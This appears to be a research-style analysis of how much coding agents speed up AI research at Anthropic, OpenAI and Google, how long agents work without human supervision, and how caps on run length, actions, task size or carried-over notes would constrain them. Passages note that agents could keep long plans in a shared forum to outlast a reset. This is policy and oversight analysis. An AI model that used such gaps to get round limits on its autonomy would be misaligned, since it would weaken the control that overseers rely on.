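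By the same arithmetic, how much a cap slows the researcher depends heavily on how much of her work the agents do. If they did 40% of it and a cap halved the coding speedup from 10 to 5, her overall speedup would fall from 1.56 to 1.47, a loss of only 6%. If they did 90%, the same cap would cut her overall speedup from 5.3 to 3.6.

The remaining work can also grow. Anthropic reports that as its staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. If the extra code adds two hours of review to the researcher's week, her speedup falls from 1.56 to 1.45. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes before they merge. In the company's retrospective test, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. This reduces reviewers' work but still leaves many bugs for them to find.

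Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar problem in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), which covers several generations of AI coding tools. Johnston and colleagues cite it as evidence that large gains on individual tasks may not fully carry over to final output, because the human work that follows is still a bottleneck.

Some of Google's staff make the same complaint. One employee told 404 Media (2026) that AI had made writing code easier, but that everything else had become the bottleneck, including tests, build times and human review. He said he could easily have AI generate 100 individual tasks, but finishing the job took as long as ever. He also described pressure to exaggerate how long projects would have taken without AI. On an internal message board, more than 160 colleagues approved a meme that contrasted a carefree author of huge AI-written changes with the haunted people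 who had to review them. Google replied that it encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools and uses their feedback to improve them. A few anonymous employees and some popular jokes can't establish how common these problems are across Google, but the complaint about review matches what Anthropic says about itself.

### A range for uplift

Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs as much code as before. On that assumption, if coding was half the work, speeding it up could at most double the number of projects, and so at most double the code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so they must be writing far more per project. How much this adds to output depends on what the extra code is worth.

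Kwa calculates uplift with a standard economic model in which more code always helps, but each additional amount helps less. If β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, M is the factor by which their code output grew, and their other work is unchanged, then uplift is M^β. For example, if β is one half and M is 8, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa shows that when people produce eight times as much code, the estimated uplift hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work, such as thinking and writing. If code is a poor substitute, people spend less time on it, so an eightfold increase requires AI to have made coding much faster, about 23 times in one of his cases, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of their time on it, and a speedup of about 5 is enough. The uplift is between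 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases, but the results agree this closely only because the multiple is near 8. Putting the filing's figure of 45 into the same equations gives an uplift anywhere from about 3.7 to 12, which is too wide a range for a useful estimate.

Kwa then tries assumptions that lower the estimate. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Developers in METR's first trial added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting the eightfold rise for this lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that extra lines explain so much of the rise, because most of it came after AI was already writing most of the code. He estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

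The pace of research rises by less than this, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that pace grows as uplift to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. This agrees with Anthropic's statements. In April 2026 it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it called the work significantly faster but still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

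For researchers and engineers at Anthropic in mid-2026, a defensible range for uplift is 1.5 to 3, most likely between 2 and 2.5. An uplift below 1.5 would put some of the world's heaviest users of AI near the bottom of what METR's broader sample reported. An uplift above 3 would require most of the extra code to be about as useful as the code engineers were already producing, or AI to help a good deal with work other than coding. By Greenblatt's rule, the range corresponds to research moving 1.25 to 1.8 times as fast. The limits of 1.5 and 3 are a judgement rather than a statistical interval, and the evidence for OpenAI and Google is thinner. Uplift has probably risen since, given how much more code Anthropic's engineers produced over the summer. The uplift comes from everything people do with AI, including three-minute fixes, so a cap on run length would put only part of it at risk.

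## What the agents do in research engineering

The jobs people give to agents determine which part of the uplift a cap would affect. Suppose the researcher who repaired the data loader now wonders whether a model learns more if the hardest examples come last. She has to design an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the result and decide what to do next. At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents now do much of the middle of such a project, while people make most of the choices at the start and the end.

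### Choosing a question and designing the experiment

Anthropic compares the range of tasks to the stages of a career. A new employee gets a specific job, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. By mid-2026 Claude could often work out the method when an engineer gave it a goal, but Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

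OpenAI reports a similar pattern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text generated by its researchers' coding agents into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents produced more text in every phase in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Measuring text understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities.

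Choosing well may matter more than it used to, because Anthropic's employees, working with capable models, come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. In the example, an agent could take less than a minute to list twenty other ways to order the training data, but the researcher might have enough computing power to test only three.

Once a researcher has picked an idea to test, an agent can do much of the experiment's design, such as proposing how large the test models should be, how many times to repeat each run, and what to compare the results with. One Anthropic employee said in May 2026 that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

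### Writing the code and making it faster

People have handed more of the coding to agents than of any other step. Many at Anthropic believe Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not everyone there agrees.

In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service that connects customers' software to its models. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Four years is about 1,000 working days, so the average fix would have taken a person little more than a day. Unless the fixes depended heavily on one another, agents with a short time limit could have made them one at a time.

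Google's best-known example is a code migration, which changes existing software to work with a new system. In the April 2026 post that gave the 75% figure, Pichai wrote that engineers and agents together had finished a particularly complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Migrations often divide into many similar edits, so the gain may not have depended on long runs.

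Agents also make existing code faster. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

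Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 is not a speedup of real training, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved. The comparison with the researcher and older models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. But the task suits an agent unusually well, because Anthropic fixed the goal in advance and the agent can check whether each change helped by timing the code. The question about hard examples offers no such quick and reliable signal.

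In May 2025, Google DeepMind published results from using AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, on production code that engineers had already made fast. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one important piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for a coming version of its AI chips after checking that the circuit still worked.

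Saving 1% of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money, but it is a much smaller gain than a 52-fold speedup. AlphaEvolve also shows that a long search doesn't require a long-running model. Its search can go on for days, but each step is a short request to a model followed by a test, and a database outside the model stores the best programs so far. A cap on each request would hardly slow the search, but a cap on the whole search could end it before it found anything useful.

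### Running and debugging

Agents are now good at diagnosing why an experiment crashed. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the same work would normally take two to three days.

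Anthropic presumably picked this case because it went well, but it still illustrates what a cap could do. A one-hour limit would have stopped Claude about halfway. A fresh agent could have continued from a list of the settings Claude had already ruled out, but only if the cap allowed such a list to carry over. Without it, the second agent would have repeated much of the first hour's work and might have run out of time in the same place.

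OpenAI's use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, among other tasks, grew notably between January and August 2026. Monitoring includes watching an experiment in progress, catching problems and getting the run back on track. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts have also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have moved.

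The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also rose, reaching its highest level in August 2026, in records that go back to January 2025. Agents probably caused some of the increase, but OpenAI's computing power grew a great deal over the same period, and researchers would have used it to run more experiments anyway.

Anthropic tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction.

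That standard is strict, but the judge may still count some failures as successes. If Claude Code gives a plausible but wrong explanation of a crash and the engineer accepts it, another Claude model reading the transcript may accept it too. The success rate could also rise without any improvement in the model if engineers learn what the agent does well and give it more of that work. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. These effects probably don't explain all of a 50-point rise, especially as OpenAI found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI also used an AI classifier, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

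### Interpreting the result and deciding what next

Suppose the model that saw the hardest examples last scores one point higher than the other. The researcher has to decide whether the difference is real, and then whether to repeat the experiment, try it on a larger model or drop the idea. Anthropic has tested how well Claude makes these kinds of choices.

Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems with Claude, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher's next step temporarily took the session off course. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposed step was better than the researcher's. The judge favored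 Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had done badly, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better research judgement than its staff. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, a model that had the better idea in 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest would have it about 29% of the time overall.

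Hindsight may also favour the models. The judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's step, which might have led to a worse one. The sample is small, so the rise from 51% to 64% comes to about 17 of the 129 moments. The test is reasonable evidence that newer models give better advice when a researcher is about to go wrong, but weak evidence about how they would run a whole investigation.

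A researcher can still gain from advice that is usually worse than her own plan if she recognises when the advice is better. Carlsmith proposed a similar arrangement, in which an AI suggests only the next step and a person decides whether to take it. An agent could therefore use the skill that Anthropic tested even under a very short cap on run length.

People struggle to do their part in this step because agents produce more than anyone can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring whole chains of agents. The researcher may therefore make her decision from an agent's summary of her experiment's results without ever seeing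 the raw results.

### A project that agents ran

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents carried out nearly all the steps themselves. They worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study a small version of the problem by training a strong model on a weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and checking how well the strong model performs.

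The score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's result is the share of that gap it recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% correct and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, which would be a score of 64.6% in this example. The agents recovered 97%, which would be 79.4%.

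The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, or about 89 hours each if they divided the time equally. They proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings on a common forum and built on one another's results. The project used roughly $18,000 of computing power, or about $22.50 per agent-hour.

The comparison with the two researchers favours the agents because they had perhaps ten times as many working hours. The project also had a numerical score, like the speed test, so the agents could keep trying methods until one scored well. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Most importantly, Anthropic reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. The agents' methods may have worked mainly because of some peculiarity of the small models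 they were testing. An experienced researcher might have suspected this earlier and accepted a lower score for a method more likely to work on other models.

Within those limits, the agents designed every experiment, and people set only the direction. The agents may not have needed long episodes to do this. The forum kept their findings outside any one agent's conversation, so a new agent could have read it and taken over from an old one. A cap that reset each agent every hour but left the forum in place might have delayed the project only by the time each new agent needed to catch up. It would also have done little to prevent long plans, because the agents could have stored those in the forum too.

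### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index was meant to show how work is divided across Anthropic's research as a whole, which can't be inferred from a few experiments and incidents.

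The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of the tasks involved in about 1,000 US occupations. Economists use it to study automation, but its descriptions are too broad to track AI research. For example, one task for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks and grouped them into the six phases that OpenAI later used to sort its agents' text. It then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI could automate it. Anthropic labels these levels AL0 to AL5.

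| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the task |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large pieces, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
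| AL5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at either the "collaborates" or the "leads" level, so at least 64% was at the "collaborates" level. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Full autonomy would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person.

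Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from internal records of its work, including Slack messages and other documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the difficulty of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard industry method. The records may also leave out some of what people do. If a researcher thinks about a result on the way home and decides to drop the project, Slack may contain only the message asking an agent to delete the files.

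The line between AL3 and AL4 is also a matter of judgement, and Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective. An agent that does most of a task under fairly close direction could reasonably be rated at either level. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a large share of it up to that level. The rise from under 1% to 26% is good evidence that people direct agents less closely than they did, but it doesn't mean Claude's contribution to research grew 26-fold.

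The scale doesn't measure time, which is its most important limitation for assessing a cap on run length. The data loader repair took three minutes and would probably count as AL4, because the agent fixed the fault from a short request and the researcher only had to approve the result. A week-long investigation could have the same rating.

METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that people remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement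 quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but outside readers cannot check how well the redacted evidence supports them.

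### How many agents the labs run

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Wilmers and colleagues found that across the company that month, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

OpenAI has published a similar ratio for its research organisation alone. It counts eight hours of agent runtime as one agent-workday. By mid-August 2026, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked.

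The two ratios cover different staff and may count agents differently, so they don't show that Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily. Neither measures how much work gets done, since runtime, like token use, includes failed attempts.

It is also hard to infer run length from the ratios. For a researcher who works an eight-hour day, 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 hours of runtime. This could be one agent running day and night, three agents running through the working day, or 50 half-hour runs. A one-hour cap would interrupt the first two but not the third. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once, including subagents (agents started by other agents), so some of the 24.8 hours come from agents working in parallel.

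In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 a day of inference, the computing used to run models rather than train them. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, these amounts would come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI calculates them from the prices it charges customers, so its own costs may be much lower. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

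The gap between the median and the 90th percentile suggests that restricting agents would affect a minority of researchers far more than the rest. But how much a cap on run length would hinder even these researchers would depend on whether they spent the $7,000 on a few long runs or hundreds of short ones.

OpenAI also says it has built an "automated research intern", a goal it set in autumn 2025 for September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

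OpenAI bases the claim on its own measurements. The definition includes no success rate, and it allows for human direction, so a system that needs help along the way can still qualify. The claim is plausible, since the crash that Claude diagnosed at Anthropic would also have taken a person two to three days. But Claude took about two hours, so work that fits OpenAI's definition doesn't necessarily require an agent to run for days. At OpenAI, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

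Google has disclosed much less about how its researchers work. Its engineers use internal agent tools, including an in-house version of Antigravity, the platform for directing coding agents that it also offers to outside developers. But Google has published nothing comparable to Anthropic's index or OpenAI's ratio of agent time to human time. The migration and AlphaEvolve show that agents have done valuable work on its software, training code and chips, but these few successes can't show how much of the work in an ordinary Google DeepMind research project is done by agents.

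## How long agents work without a person

A cap on run length would interrupt little work if people already check on their agents every few minutes, but a lot if agents often work through the night. The labs have published many figures in hours, but those figures measure different things.

### Four kinds of hours

The runtime of a turn is the clock time from a person's message until the agent stops. A person's daily runtime is the total runtime of all the turns she started that day, including turns that ran at the same time. Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the task without AI. The time between interventions is how long an agent works before someone answers its question, approves an action or corrects it.

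One job can score very differently on each measure. The researcher asks an agent to make the data loader read compressed files. It works for 30 minutes, then stops to ask which of two formats she wants. She answers, and it works for another hour. Twenty minutes into that hour, the agent tries to delete some old files, and the harness holds back the command until she approves it. A skilled engineer would have needed six hours for the job. The same day, she has two other agents working on unrelated jobs for three hours each.

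| Measure | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Longest turn | 60 minutes | The second turn |
| Longest time between interventions | 40 minutes | From her approval to the end of the job |
| Human time | 6 hours | The engineer's time without AI |
| Her daily runtime | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours on this job and 6 on the others |

An agent can also work without a person for longer than any single turn if a timer or another agent starts its next turn.

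OpenAI sorted tasks by how long it estimated a person would take to do them. In September, Fortune (2026) reported these estimates as the agents' own times, writing that the tasks "took agents between four and eight hours". The agents may have needed much less time.

An agent's runtime can also be far longer than the time a person would need for the same work. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, ran continuously for more than 24 hours in the company's internal tests, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Makes Coding Leap With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Launch*. Yet METR estimated that the same model would succeed only half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes, a figure AIgazine reported as a record. A long run doesn't prove that a model can do hard work, because an agent can spend a day on a series of small tasks or on failed attempts at a single one.

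### Most turns are short

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns across all interactive use of Claude Code, by customers and its own staff. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that the fall was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

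Clock time also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely generating text would take 18 minutes in that mode. If agents get faster, the same cap in minutes will allow more work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead of minutes, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each message from the user set off about 10 actions on average, though sometimes more than 100. Experts got about 12 actions from each message and novices about 5. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Even when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do, it took only about 16 actions per turn.

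Both studies leave out non-interactive use, such as a script that starts Claude Code every night to check the day's results. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. These runs are the least likely to have a person nearby, so the published figures probably understate how often agents work alone for a long time.

### How people supervise their agents

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action the agent takes. Full auto-approval removes that requirement. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

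The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks that beginners check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

Claude Code often stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% were to request missing access, such as a password, which a more capable model would still have to ask for.

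Anthropic reports that its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't establish that agents worked alone for longer, because sessions may have become shorter. An average of 5.4 interventions divides a session into 6.4 stretches of work, and 3.3 interventions divide it into 4.3. If the average session had shrunk from 64 minutes to 43, the average stretch would have remained ten minutes.

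Anthropic concludes that models could work more independently than people currently let them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason it gives is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. You would expect this if people were gradually learning to trust abilities the models already had, although the product and its users were changing too.

Its other reason is a comparison with METR's tests. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. This comparison is weak because it sets human working time against the agent's runtime. Anthropic itself warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes.

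An overhang is still plausible, because so few turns come close to that length. But many turns are short because the user wanted something small, and a more trusting user would have asked for the same thing.

### Many agents at once

Johnston and colleagues measured the daily runtime of Codex among OpenAI's own staff. They added up the time Codex took to respond to each request and any gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses, when the agent might be waiting for a test to finish. They excluded longer gaps, which often mean that an agent is paused or waiting for its user, as well as batch scripts and other non-interactive turns.

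These rules can make a research episode look shorter than it was. If an agent starts a three-hour training run and waits silently for the result, its runtime excludes those three hours. If it checks on the run every 20 minutes, all three hours count.

On June 11, 2026, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. No single turn can have run longer than the day's total, so at least half of the employees who used Codex that day started no interactive turn that ran longer than 2.5 hours. A cap of that length would not have affected any of their interactive work.

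At the 99th percentile, employees ran about 71 hours of turns in an average day, nearly 88% more than on April 7. They did this by running several agents at once, so the total could come from a few long turns or dozens of short ones. The method assigns a turn's whole length to the day it began, so a single three-day turn could account for 71 hours on one day, but an employee could only average 71 hours that way by starting another such turn every day, and would soon have three running at once.

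In the week before June 11, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at the same time at least once, and only 10.7% never ran more than one, compared with about two-thirds of outside customers. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and over 10% were running at least 16, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Total agent time had by then reached about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays.

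When a researcher runs agents in parallel, each probably works longer without a person, even if its turns don't get longer. A researcher who divides her attention equally among 16 agents can give each less than four minutes an hour. An agent that stops to ask a question may wait a while for an answer, and she may not notice that an agent has gone wrong until it has finished.

### Larger jobs, with help along the way

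People are also giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a classifier read the requests of a small sample of customers with personal accounts and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each. The share of these customers who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

A customer counted toward that quarter after just one such request in a month, so the figure is not the share of requests that were this large. It also includes requests that the agent failed to complete. The first message in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for work that would take a person over an hour, which suggests that people hand over a big piece of work and then return with smaller corrections.

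In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be anything from a one-line hint to a complete change of plan, and OpenAI didn't publish how long the agents worked before one occurred. But if a person intervenes, the job already has at least one point where someone could review it and start a new agent.

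Agents have since become better at finishing such tasks alone. In November, OpenAI estimated that between March and October agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

The success rate also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the rate was 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

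Monitoring is unusual because it can take a lot of time but very little effort. An agent that watches a week-long training run may stay active all week, though a person would need only a few minutes for each check. A fresh agent could probably make the next check from a short note, so the long runtime doesn't mean the work needs a long episode.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figures for how long AI can work come from METR's tests, and they are in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

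p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

METR says a time horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. METR also counts only coherent tasks that can't be trivially split, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

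The most capable model for which METR has published a horizon is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR also added a warning then that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the model's 50% horizon was around 16 hours or longer. The commentator Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in November. Todd extrapolated this estimate from Anthropic's internal index of model capability.

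Even the measured values are very uncertain at this length. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of where its ability ended. The human completion times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

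The horizons are much shorter in the labs' own work. Naam calculates from data the companies released that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

OpenAI's November success rates give a similar result. If the tasks in its two groups averaged three and six hours, rates of 46% and 35% fit METR's curve with k at about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours. The same curve gives an 80% success rate for tasks of about 17 minutes. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, especially for tasks much shorter than three hours, but the calculation makes Naam's figure more believable.

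Part of the gap between the four-hour and 16-minute figures arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the code. An engineer who knows the code well might do the same task in a fraction of the time, so the task would count as shorter inside a lab. Naam mentions estimates that familiarity with the code could make up to a tenfold difference. Real tasks are also messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

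Low reliability gives people a reason to stay involved, regardless of any rules on run length. If an agent fails at roughly half of the tasks that would take a researcher three hours, she has to check every result, and it would often be better to check the work before the agent finishes.

### The missing distribution

Estimating what a cap would interrupt requires knowing how much of a lab's useful work comes from runs above a given length, which no lab has published.

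Turn length alone doesn't determine how much of the useful work happens in long turns. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, the long one makes up 0.1% of the turns but about 6% of the runtime. It could contribute none of the useful work if the agent failed, or more than half if the agent found the fault holding up a training run.

Some long unattended runs produce useful work. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour run at Google in which the model looked for ways to speed up a public code library. The engineers rejected four of its changes and adopted two, which cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions and made the library 21% faster to load from scratch.

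A one-hour cap would have lost nothing if the model found both changes in the first hour, but it might have lost both if the model needed most of the night to work out how nearly 800 files fitted together. Google also chose this run to promote a new model, so it doesn't show how often the company's engineers leave agents working overnight.

METR's review of Anthropic doesn't give outside readers a breakdown of work by run length. If METR saw one, it may be among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

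The labs could probably use records they already keep to estimate roughly how much of their agents' successful work comes from tasks with long turns. Anthropic and OpenAI both time their agents' turns and use AI classifiers to judge whether tasks succeeded. They could sort the successful tasks by longest turn and weight each by the time it would have taken a person. They would also have to include the scripted and scheduled runs that their published studies leave out.

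## What a cap would have to limit

Even a full record of turn lengths wouldn't show what work a cap would interrupt, because that depends on what the cap limits. It could limit clock time, the number of actions or tokens, the size of the job, what carries over from one run to the next, or the span of time over which training rewards the agent. A rule that stops an agent after an hour, for example, affects different work from a rule that deletes its notes every night.

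### Five possible limits

A cap on clock time stops an agent a set number of hours after it starts. It is the easiest cap to enforce, because the harness needs only a timer, and it ends all overnight runs. But a lab could make up part of the loss by using a faster model or running more agents at once.

A cap on actions or tokens stops an agent after, say, 500 tool calls or a million tokens of output. This limits how much the agent can plan and do in one run, however fast it works, and doesn't count time spent waiting. But a single tool call might do as little as read a short file or as much as start a script that runs for a week.

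A cap on size would forbid assignments that would take a skilled person longer than a set time. It would rule out "improve the data pipeline this quarter" but allow "fix the last batch". Someone would have to estimate the human time before the work starts, and even METR relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks. This cap also would not stop an agent from spending a week on a one-day job.

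A cap on carried-over state limits what one run can leave for the next. The strictest version deletes everything except what a person copies into the next brief. Looser versions might keep tested code but delete notes, or keep notes up to a certain length. The cap directly limits an agent's ability to carry out long plans across runs, but it has no effect within a single run, which could last a month.

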